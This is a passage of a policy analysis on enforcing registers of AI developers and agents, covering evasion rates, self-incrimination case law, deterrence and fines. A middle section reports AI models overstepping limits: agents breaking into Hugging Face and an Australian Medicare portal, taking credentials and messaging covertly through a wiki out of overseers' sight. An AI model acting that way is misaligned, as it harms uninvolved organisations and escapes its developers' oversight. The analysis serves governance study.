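Most of the benefit comes when nearly all honest operators have registered. When half of them have, the chance that an unregistered operator is an evader only doubles, and inspectors still need dozens of checks to find one. Going from 950 to 980 registrations raises that chance from 20 to 50 percent. A state that wants to use a register to find evaders should therefore make registration easy and advertise it widely, since every honest operator who forgets to file or is put off by a burdensome form makes evaders harder to find.

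The calculation assumes that the state can detect unregistered clusters by some other means, such as electricity records or satellite images. If officials know only about the 950 clusters on the register, they can rule those out but won't know where to search for the others.

Partial visibility helps only if evaders are about as visible as everyone else, and they probably aren't, because they have more reason to hide. If inspectors can locate all 40 of the forgetful operators but only 2 of the 10 evasive ones, a random check of those 42 will find an evasive operator about 5 percent of the time. The other 8 evasive operators are out of reach however many checks the inspectors make.

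Evaders can also register with false information. If 5 of the 10 did so, the unregistered group would shrink to 45 clusters, 5 of them run by evaders, and a check there would find an evader 11 percent of the time. The other 5 would be among the 955 registered clusters, which inspectors had stopped checking. Inspectors would have to audit some registered clusters too, which would use up part of the time the register saves.

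The numbers suit clusters better than models. Clusters are large, use a lot of power and stay in one place, so a state could plausibly compile an independent list of them, but nobody could do the same for privately held copies of a model.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

In the United States, the Constitution can prevent the state from punishing people for staying off a register. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody has to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, so a person may be able to refuse to register if doing so would amount to confessing a crime.

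The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, such as machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. People who only possessed such a weapon had to register it if someone had made or transferred it without following the Act's rules for makers and sellers, so most people with a duty to register already risked prosecution. The form required their name, address, where they kept the weapon and any felony convictions.

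Prosecutors charged Haynes with possessing an unregistered firearm. The Court held that he could not be punished because he had properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination, and registering would have exposed him to a "real and appreciable" risk of prosecution. The privilege was a full defence to charges of failing to register or possessing an unregistered weapon. The Court stressed that Congress could still regulate and tax guns by other means.

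On the same day, in *Marchetti v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to gambling. People who accepted bets had to pay a $50 annual tax and register with the tax authority, giving their addresses and the names of their employees. Almost every state banned most gambling, and tax offices gave any prosecutor who asked a list of those who had paid. The government argued from earlier rulings that a gambler could keep his privilege against self-incrimination by giving up gambling. The Court rejected this argument because the privilege protects the guilty as well as the innocent.

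Both decisions drew on *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board*, a 1965 case about registering members of the Communist Party. The U.S. Supreme Court found in that case that an offer of immunity was inadequate because investigators could still use a member's registration as a lead to other evidence.

These rulings give some support to the claim that registration binds only the law-abiding. For a short time, an honest owner who forgot to register could have less protection from prosecution than a gangster whose registration would have incriminated him. *National Firearms Act*, a history by the ATF, the federal agency that enforces the law, describes the 1934 Act as "virtually unenforceable" after Haynes.

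Congress fixed the Act within the year by changing who registers. Makers and importers now register the weapons they produce or bring in, and a seller registers each weapon to its buyer. The seller must submit an application with the buyer's fingerprints and photograph, and can't hand over the weapon until the government approves it. A person who already has an unregistered weapon can't register it, and possessing it is a crime. Congress also barred prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of an offence the registrant committed before or at the time of filing.

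In Freed, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the revised National Firearms Act. The seller now made any incriminating statement, and the buyer's fingerprints helped make him a lawful owner. The defendants worried that the information might incriminate them later, but the Court said the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

Congress therefore made the rule enforceable by moving the duty to register from the person most likely to evade it to the supplier. It also required official approval for each transfer, which is closer to licensing than to registration. The advocates' plan to make customers check AI models relies on a similar idea, with buyers rather than suppliers as the gatekeepers.

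### Why companies cannot claim the privilege

The self-incrimination cases are a minor obstacle to a register of AI developers, because nearly all of those developers are companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, who had incorporated his business and was its president, objected when a grand jury demanded its records, arguing that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed the early twentieth-century rule that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

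The Court ruled against Braswell by five votes to four. It reasoned that a corporation can act only through people, so he would hand over the records as the company's representative, and the company had no privilege for him to claim. If he had still been running the business in his own name, he could have tried to show that producing the records would incriminate him. The Court did bar prosecutors from telling a jury that he had handed over the records. It left open what should happen if a company has only one employee, since a jury would then know who had produced them.

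A frontier developer with hundreds of staff falls well outside that exception. If the executive who would normally sign its registration statement feared prosecution, the company would probably have to find someone else to sign.

An individual who trained a large model in his own name would have a better argument, but probably not a winning one. The gun and gambling rules were aimed at groups of suspected criminals, whereas a general registration duty would cover everyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. In an older case that Marchetti left standing, the Court held that a man had to file an income tax return even though it might reveal illegal alcohol sales. By analogy, an AI developer would have to file but might be able to decline a particular question, such as where he got export-controlled chips. His claim would be stronger if officials used the register to enforce export controls,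 as the advocates want. Congress could weaken his claim by limiting what prosecutors may do with a filing, as it did for guns.

The dispute has also come up over the Corporate Transparency Act, a federal law that requires companies to report their owners. *Transparency Act Violates Constitution, Groups Tell 11th Circ* (Olivo, 2024) reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and other groups told a federal appeals court that the law violates the privilege. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, the court upheld the Act against two other constitutional challenges, one over Congress's power to regulate commerce and one over unreasonable searches. In rejecting the second, the court relied on the Act being a "uniform and limited reporting requirement", a description that would also fit a modest register of AI developers.

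### Registering AI agents

Some advocates would extend registration from models to AI agents, which take a general instruction and carry it out by sending emails, making purchases or running software. To show what such agents may eventually do, Hadfield describes a test devised by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. An agent gets $100,000 and has a few months to turn it into $1 million on a retail website. To pass, it might have to hire people, sign supply contracts and set prices. If it broke a contract, the supplier would need to know whom to sue.

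Hadfield compares registering agents with registering companies. A supplier who wants to sue a company doesn't need to track down its shareholders, because the company has registered an address for legal papers. She proposes that the law require agents to have a public, traceable identity, which under some liability rules would lead to a responsible person or business. Anyone who dealt with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. If the agent broke the law, the state could revoke the registration, and the agent would lose most of its economic value because nobody could lawfully trade with it.

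In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more technical version. They would register each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies, and attach machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They also want organisations to admit only registered agents, and acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of its limits.

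Both proposals depend on gatekeepers even more than model registration does, because agents are easy to copy and a state could hardly inspect them one by one. A shop can refuse an unregistered agent only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. An agent that logs in through a normal web browser, with its owner's password and bank card, may look like any other customer. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already use agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge. If so, many of the intended gatekeepers don't yet know which agents are running in their own systems.

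The gatekeeper also needs a reason to turn away a paying customer. A small shop may prefer the sale if the fine is low and officials rarely check, and a shop in a country without the rule has no reason to refuse. If enough sellers accept unregistered agents, revoking a registration has little effect on the agent's owner. The identification must also be hard to forge or borrow, or an evader could attach a registered agent's credentials to an unregistered one.

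A rule against serving unregistered agents can stop only those that ask for service. An agent that runs an online shop needs banks, suppliers and delivery companies, so the rule could put it out of business if well enforced. But an agent that breaks into a company's computers doesn't need the company to accept it as a customer. Blycha and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved agents from OpenAI. A registration check at the point of sale would not have stopped that attack.

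## The case that registered developers are themselves a main source of harm

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which should be among the first companies on New York's register. In several other incidents of 2026, a model that a well-known developer was training or testing also broke into an uninvolved organisation's computers. These cases support a different answer to the sceptics, that people who hide from the register are the wrong ones to focus on. If the most dangerous systems come from a few large companies that couldn't hide, a rule that binds only visible companies still covers much of the risk.

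### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers as businesses, rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They leave open what those firms would have to do, which could range from publishing information about their riskiest activities to accepting the constant inspection that nuclear power plants undergo.

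Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute is still a good guide to what a model can do, and they think many dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models could be dangerous together when neither is alone, for instance if a highly capable agent contains no information about making biological weapons but a weaker model at the same company does. They compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

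The incidents of 2026 fit this argument well. They happened during training and testing, and some involved models that the companies never meant to release. McKernon and colleagues designed a registry in which developers register a model before public deployment, so it would not have included those models.

A company might avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this, such as the tests banking regulators use to identify companies under common control. New York similarly counts affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the manoeuvre would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for companies that raise money and sell products in public, but would be less so for a covert project.

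New York measures a company's size by revenue instead of research spending. A laboratory that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on research and earns $100 million from customers would meet the Carnegie paper's trigger, but it wouldn't have to register in New York, however large its models were.

Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier. They "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models. They think strict controls on possessing and using them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments. They favor heavy spending to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, a position close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. They claim only that the largest developers will pose distinctive risks whatever happens elsewhere, and in 2025 they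 had to illustrate this mostly with imagined cases.

### What the companies' own models did

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented real case. OpenAI says it happened during cybersecurity evaluations of several models, and that a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and they communicated through unauthorized channels, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified itself five days later.

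OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble, with agents communicating in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. The company missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board earlier in the year, and that the company said nothing about it for weeks.

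The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of what happened in May therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed the signs.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to a statement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. Six runs out of 141,006 is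 about one in 23,500.

The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden item. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies them as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, that left the test environment connected to the internet. On that account, the two companies share responsibility, but only Anthropic would have to register in New York. Irregular would have to register only if it also trained very large models and earned enough to count as large.

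There is much less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item, says that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It cites only unspecified earlier reports, so the claim is weak evidence unless Google or the affected companies confirm it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model entered a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it went beyond the public part of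 the site.

OpenAI said its agent ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The company found no sign that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggested this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

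The delay drew as much criticism as the breach. In the dates below, the announcement date comes from news reports and the deadline is hypothetical. The other dates come from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
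| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 15 August | Hypothetical deadline, 72 hours later | 57 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
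| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. New York's 72-hour rule would not normally allow that delay, because the 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. National Law Review warns companies not to assume they can wait for final confirmation.

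If Australia had had a 72-hour reporting rule that covered this kind of breach, and OpenAI's internal record of 12 August had started the clock, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The delay matters mainly because the portal still had the same weakness, and someone with worse intentions could have used it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

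A reporting deadline, however, wouldn't have prevented the breach or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it. Better monitoring might do more. Speaking for OpenAI, Kwon told the hearing that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

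A quick report may also be less accurate, although OpenAI's slow report was wrong too. OpenAI wrote in a September email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later stated that the model had retrieved some. New York deals with this problem by letting developers amend a report. Kwon likewise told the hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

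The report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI emailed the agency's address for public tip-offs, and nobody there noticed for almost 36 hours. New York's register would have helped little, because it gives officials three contacts at the company, and OpenAI needed a contact in the government. New York's rule would also have sent the report to DIGIT, which may pass it to other government bodies but doesn't have to. The Act doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

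### Whether New York would count the Medicare breach

The breach probably falls outside New York's definition of a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives four ways to meet that definition:

- **Access to model weights.** Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results. The Medicare breach didn't involve any weights.
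- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The portal held aggregate statistics, and nothing suggests a risk anywhere near the Act's threshold for a catastrophe.
- **Loss of control.** A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI arguably did lose control of the model, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test designed to elicit such behaviour doesn't count. By the public accounts, the model got round the restrictions on a government website, and there is no indication that it deceived OpenAI.

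The model would also have to be above the Act's compute threshold, and OpenAI's published statements about the breach don't include a figure for the model's training compute. So even if the Act had been in force and had applied in Australia, the 72-hour period would probably never have started, and OpenAI could have waited until September without breaking that rule.

The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to meeting the definition, because the agents used unauthorized channels inside OpenAI's systems. The state would still have to argue that the agents were deceiving their developer and that their conduct showed an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that it was running a hacking test with reduced safeguards. That reply is weak if the agents did deceive the company, because the exception applies only to tests designed to elicit deception.

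An earlier New York text, which the March amendment replaced, had a wider definition. In the New York State Senate's wording, it included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that this was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare model's conduct fits the description of autonomous behavior better than it fits the requirement for evidence of increased risk. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same injury requirement for loss of control as New York's current one.

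*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, would count any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong forum post whose author isn't a lawyer, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the Medicare breach would probably qualify. A definition that broad could produce many reports, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

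The state also depends on the companies to find these incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of records for similar behaviour, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An outside inspector couldn't easily repeat that search, so a company might well succeed in hiding an incident. New York's maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million, which is less than the company says it spends on two days of searching.

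### Harm that customers and strangers cause

These incidents leave out people who deliberately misuse a registered company's model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases, although Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks 'Claude Mythos'* describes them as having infiltrated roughly 30.

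A register of AI developers would have listed Anthropic but not the spies. Anthropic acted as a gatekeeper because it detected the campaign and could close the accounts involved. Registration might help an investigator reach the right person at the company sooner, but it doesn't require the company to watch for spies among its customers.

OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia for breaking its rules on potential violence but didn't tell the police, and the user later became a suspect in a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April 2026, according to AI Blogpost's *OpenAI's Altman Apologizes for Delayed Reporting of Troubling ChatGPT Activity* (2026). A warning might or might not have prevented the shooting. A duty to warn the police would have addressed the failure for which Altman apologised, but registration would not, because OpenAI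 was already easy to find.

Criminals can also run downloaded open-weight models, which no registered company controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has little to offer here, as they accept.

The following table applies New York's rules to each kind of harm. The last column leaves out the Act's other duties, such as incident reports and safety frameworks.

| Kind of harm | Who causes it | Would that party be on the register? | What registration alone would add |
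|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model breaks into outside systems during training or testing | The developer, sometimes with a testing partner | A large developer yes, a testing partner usually no | Contacts for officials, but no news of the incident |
| Someone steals a model or an algorithm | The thief, with help from the developer's poor security | The developer yes, the thief no | A contact for investigators, but no check on security |
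| Spies or criminals misuse a model that a company hosts | The customer | No, though the company would be | A contact who can help trace the account |
| A chatbot user goes on to commit violence | The user | No, though the company would be | A contact for the police, but no duty to warn them |
| A criminal runs a downloaded open-weight model | The criminal | No, though the model's developer might be | Almost nothing |
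| A smaller developer's model causes harm | The developer | No, if it is below either threshold | Nothing |

Registration alone adds little even in the rows where the responsible company would be on the register, because large companies are already easy to find. Australia knew how to find OpenAI but did not know what its model had done in June. The incidents therefore make a stronger case for duties to monitor models, secure test environments and report breaches than for a register.

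They also can't establish that large developers cause most of the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic found many of these breaches by searching their own records and published them. Criminals who run their own models don't publish anything similar, so their share is harder to see. The number of organisations affected also doesn't measure severity. OpenAI has notified more organisations than the spies targeted with Claude Code, but a model that strays into a statistics portal while looking up medicine costs does far less damage than a successful espionage operation would.

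## How enforceability is assessed

Two calculations help to judge whether a register will reach evaders. The first, which legislators can do before they pass the law, compares what an evader gains by staying off the register with what they can expect to lose. The second totals the harm the register prevents among registrants, careless companies and evaders. It can start from guesses, but better figures are available only once the law is in force and officials look for the people it missed.

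### When a penalty deters

Economists usually start from a simple model of the offender. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person breaks a law if he expects to get more out of it than he would from using his time and money in some other way. On this view offenders don't need unusual motives, only unusual costs or benefits. The value of an offence to the offender is

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

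Here p is the chance of conviction, Y is everything the offender gains, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U measures how much he values a given sum. If he cares only about the average outcome and not about risk, the formula simplifies to Y − p × f. The penalty therefore deters him when

p × f > Y

To deter a company from evading registration, the chance of getting caught times the penalty has to exceed the gain. A company that saves $2 million by not registering and faces a $5 million fine will register if it puts the chance of getting caught above 40 percent. The company acts on its own estimate of that chance, so an inspection programme it has not heard of will not deter it.

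Most people care about risk. A 50 percent chance of a $2 million fine and a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine both cost $1 million on average, but the second deters a cautious company more than one that likes risk. Many people with experience of the courts believe that making punishment more likely deters offenders better than making it more severe. Becker shows that if they are right, offenders must prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments in use.

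This affects how a state should spend its money. Catching offenders takes staff and equipment, whereas a fine only transfers money. If offenders dislike risk or are indifferent to it, Becker concludes that the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. He notes that English-speaking countries tended to follow this policy in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

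A register of AI developers could use larger fines to deter evasion only up to a point. No company can pay more than it owns, so a start-up with $10 million in the bank has no more reason to fear a $1 billion fine than a $10 million one. Courts may also be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine for failing to file a form, and very large fines would frighten honest companies that are unsure whether they have to register. Once fines are as high as they can reasonably go, the state can deter more evaders only by catching more of them.

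Becker also asks how many offences a society should tolerate, because catching the last few offenders may cost more than the harm they do. That is a reason to accept some missing entries from small companies in a register and focus effort on the few companies that could do serious damage.

### The AI fines as deterrents

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which its registration duty begins. The EU's maximum, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined 15 percent of its turnover.

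Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue would gain $5 million by keeping a model secret from the authorities. The next table shows the minimum chance of getting caught that would deter the company under each maximum penalty, treating one euro as one dollar.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one year without a filing | $365,000 | 0.07% | Even certainty is not enough |
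| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York, first violation before the amendment | $10 million | 2% | 50% |
| EU | $15 million | 3% | 33% |

New York's maximum penalty stays the same as a company grows, but the EU's rises with turnover. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, so a less than 1 percent chance of incurring it would be enough to outweigh a $5 million gain from secrecy. But a company of that size might value secrecy much more highly. If it stood to gain $200 million, the chance would again have to exceed 33 percent.

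Actual fines may fall well below the maximum. Before fining a provider, the Commission must hear from it and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. New York's larger penalties also depend on the severity of the violation.

An ordinary company has much less than $5 million to gain from staying off New York's register, but it would avoid paying its share of DIGIT's running costs. If those costs each year equaled the $10.4 million that the state has budgeted for the Act, and ten companies split them equally, each would owe $1.04 million a year. A company caught after a year without filing would owe the same $1.04 million plus $365,000 in daily fines, or about $1.4 million. A company considering only money would therefore register only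 if it thought its chance of being caught was above 74 percent.

The actual bill is uncertain because part of the budget pays for setting up computer systems, according to Finance.ua, and the state may not divide the costs equally. If the $1 million penalty also applied, the chance of being caught needed to make filing cheaper would fall to about 43 percent. OpenAI couldn't hide from DIGIT, so even the small fine makes filing cheaper for it. The small fine isn't enough for a company that thinks it has an even chance of going unnoticed, which is the kind of company the sceptics have in mind.

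### What fines leave out

A fine is often the smallest part of what a company stands to lose. *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer with $1.2 billion a year in European sales would lose about $100 million for each month off the market, more than 270 times what New York could collect in a year of daily fines.

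A European provider also gains little by obstructing an investigation, because withholding a document, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model for evaluation carries the same maximum fine as the original breach. The RAISE Act contains no comparable power to inspect, although New York's attorney general can investigate companies under other state laws.

The Act's text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* provides for civil penalties but doesn't mention injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The attorney general could perhaps seek one under general state law on illegal business conduct, since the Act leaves existing remedies in place. An order to stop operating an unregistered model in New York would worry most developers far more than a penalty of $1,000 a day. As the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out, the Act gives private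 parties no right to sue over violations, so a rival or an injured customer can't bring a case under it if the state doesn't.

Personal liability matters because the executive who decides not to file usually isn't the person who pays the company's fine. Guha and colleagues describe a register with penalties for individuals. Anyone who agrees to act for a foreign government or other foreign principal in the United States must register with the Department of Justice within ten days, and a wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. Prison costs the state more than a fine, as Becker notes, but it can deter someone who can't afford a fine.

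None of these sanctions works on everyone. A developer with no European customers doesn't fear losing them, and the threat of prison means little to a person in a country that won't extradite him.

### How much harm the register prevents

Deterrence is only part of the assessment, because a register can also reduce harm among people who were always going to comply. A simple sum covers all the groups:

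harm prevented = sum over groups of (share of harm × chance of being reached × reduction once reached)

The figures in the next table are invented. The chance of reaching registrants is slightly below 100 percent because some statements will be false or out of date. The reduction in harm is larger for evaders, on the assumption that officials can shut down those they catch, while registrants stay in business under fairly light duties.

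| Group | Chance of being reached | Reduction once reached | Share of harm, mostly compliant case | Harm prevented | Share of harm, mostly evasive case | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrants | 0.95 | 0.3 | 50% | 14.3% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Careless companies | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20% | 3.6% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Evaders | 0.2 | 0.5 | 30% | 3.0% | 90% | 9.0% |
| Total | | | 100% | 20.9% | 100% | 11.3% |

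The same law with the same enforcement prevents about 21 percent of the harm in the mostly compliant case and about 11 percent when evaders cause 90 percent of the harm. In the second case, about four-fifths of the benefit comes from the few evaders who get caught. If officials caught none of them, the register would prevent only about 2 percent of the harm, and the sceptics would be right. In the mostly compliant case, it would still prevent about 18 percent.

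The sum can also be used to decide where to spend the next dollar. Doubling the chance of reaching an evader, from 0.2 to 0.4, prevents another 3 percent of the harm in the mostly compliant case and another 9 percent in the mostly evasive case. Raising the reduction among registrants from 0.3 to 0.4 prevents almost 5 percent more in the mostly compliant case but only half a percent more in the mostly evasive case. People who disagree about who causes the harm will therefore disagree about enforcement, even if they accept all the other numbers.

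The figures in the reduction column are easy to overestimate. They should include only what the register adds to existing criminal law, publicity and the developer's own precautions. A reduction of 0.3 among registrants is hard to believe for a filing that requires as little information as New York's, since officials already know where to find OpenAI. At 0.05, registrants would contribute about 2 percent to the total instead of 14.

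Some developers also belong to none of the three groups because they lawfully stay below the threshold. If they caused a fifth of all harm, and the three groups kept their proportions, the 21 percent would fall to about 17. A higher fine turns some evaders into registrants, and a burdensome form does the opposite, so an analyst should redo the whole calculation for each version of a proposal instead of changing only one column.

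### Estimating the missing numbers

After the law takes effect, officials can replace some of the guesses with estimates. The most straightforward method is a random audit, provided the sample is drawn from everyone who might have to register, because an audit of the register alone can find false statements but not companies that failed to register.

Suppose officials list 1,000 companies with enough computing power to fall under a registration law, inspect 100 at random, and find 4 that should have registered but hadn't. The best estimate is that 4 percent of the listed companies, or about 40, are in violation, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. If the inspectors had found no violations, the rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If inspectors overlook half the violations, officials must double the estimate.

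Audits need legal powers and staff, so an easier method is to check the register against records kept by others. For New York, an official could list every corporate group with more than $500 million in revenue that has released a model with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, then look for names missing from the register. This is easier because companies must include every name under which they do business in their filings. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. Both methods work for companies that operate openly. To find a hidden training run, officials would need other records, such as chip sales or electricity use.

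Matching finds some of the missing people but doesn't reveal how many remain. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count fish, can estimate the total from two incomplete lists:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

A hypothetical law requires anyone selling AI agents to register. A search of advertisements finds 40 unregistered sellers, customers' complaints name 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The complaints therefore name 12 of the 40 advertisers, or 30 percent. If they name the same proportion of all unregistered sellers, the 30 sellers named are 30 percent of a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 58 different sellers, so about 42 are still unknown.

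Capture-recapture works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a seller more likely to appear on the other. But heavy advertisers have more customers and attract more complaints, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 20 names on both lists instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 60. Careful evaders, who don't advertise and whose customers don't complain, appear on neither list, so the estimate will miss most of them. The method would also be pointless for New York's register, which covers so few companies that an official could investigate each one.

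Test purchases measure how reliably suppliers turn away unregistered customers. An inspector poses as a customer without a registration number and tries to rent computing power or buy a service that the law reserves for registered parties. If 35 of 50 suppliers refuse, the refusal rate is 70 percent, but an evader can try several suppliers. If each supplier decides independently, the chance that five in a row refuse is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the evader has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding within five attempts. Test purchases should therefore measure how long a determined buyer takes to succeed as well as how often a single supplier refuses.

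Investigators have to estimate each group's share of the harm by tracing incidents, and some incidents will never lead to a culprit. Suppose they trace 60 of 100 equally serious incidents to registered companies, 10 to careless ones and 5 to evaders, and can't trace the other 25. Evaders then caused between 5 and 30 percent of the harm. The upper end deserves attention because evaders try not to be traced.

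The hardest figure to estimate is probably how much registration reduces harm from the parties it reaches. If there were hundreds of registrants, an analyst could compare companies just above the threshold with similar ones just below it. Ten registrants are too few for a statistical comparison, so officials have to judge case by case whether the register changed anything.

### Why counts of registrants and prosecutions mislead

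Governments often report how many parties have registered and how many they have prosecuted, because these numbers are easy to collect. Neither number measures any term in the sum. A register with 8 companies might include every company that must file, or only 8 out of 80, and the count doesn't measure how much harm those companies cause.

In Becker's model, the number of convictions equals the chance of conviction times the number of offences, so 20 convictions could mean that the state caught 20 percent of 100 offenders or 2 percent of 1,000. If convictions double the next year, either enforcement has improved or evasion has spread. Zero prosecutions could mean that everyone complied, that nobody looked, or that officials found violations and did nothing, as happened with the US register of clinical trials that Guha and colleagues describe. An estimate of the total number of offences removes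 this ambiguity. If a capture-recapture estimate puts the number of unregistered sellers at 100 and officials caught 15 of them in a year, the yearly chance of getting caught is about 15 percent, which an analyst can put into the deterrence condition.

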